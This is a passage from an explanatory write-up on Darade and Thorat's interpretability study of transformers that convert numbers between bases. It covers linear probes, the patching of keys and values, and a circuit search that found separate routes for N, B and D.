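where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B takes the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 255 in base 7 is 513. For D = 1, one divides 255 by 7, rounds 36.4 down to 36, and takes the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 1. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of N and B that they had not seen in training.

To check whether the models follow these steps, Darade and Thorat trained linear probes, which predict a value from a weighted sum of the residual stream. At the position of D, the probes could predict Bᴰ almost perfectly, and they explained 96% of the variation in N / Bᴰ. But probes could also predict some of these values fairly well from untrained networks, so these results alone don't show that the model calculates the quotient there and sends it to the output.

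The researchers then tested what the output positions receive from the position of D by replacing the keys and values read there with those from another prompt. If this route carries the quotient, changing N, B or D in the other prompt should change the answer. When the prompts differed only in N or only in B, the models always kept their original answer. When the prompts differed only in D, the models gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. This route therefore carries D and not the quotient, even though the quotient is readable at that position.

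To find the other routes, they worked backwards from the output and kept a connection between token positions only if removing it noticeably reduced accuracy. The resulting circuits kept 28% of the possible connections and averaged 93.40% accuracy. N, B and D travel to the output positions mostly by separate routes, and the model combines them there. It is not yet known how the model combines them, and it may still follow the formula at that point.

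Seventeen of the 18 connections appeared in the circuits of all three models, so this search gives far more stable results than the searches for sheaves. But Darade and Thorat describe the circuit as sufficient, not as unique or minimal. They used the same rule for every model, and each connection is a coarse unit that can include many heads. The rule also tests each connection while the others still work, so it can discard one that has a backup. Discarding such connections may account for some of the missing 6.4 percentage points of accuracy.
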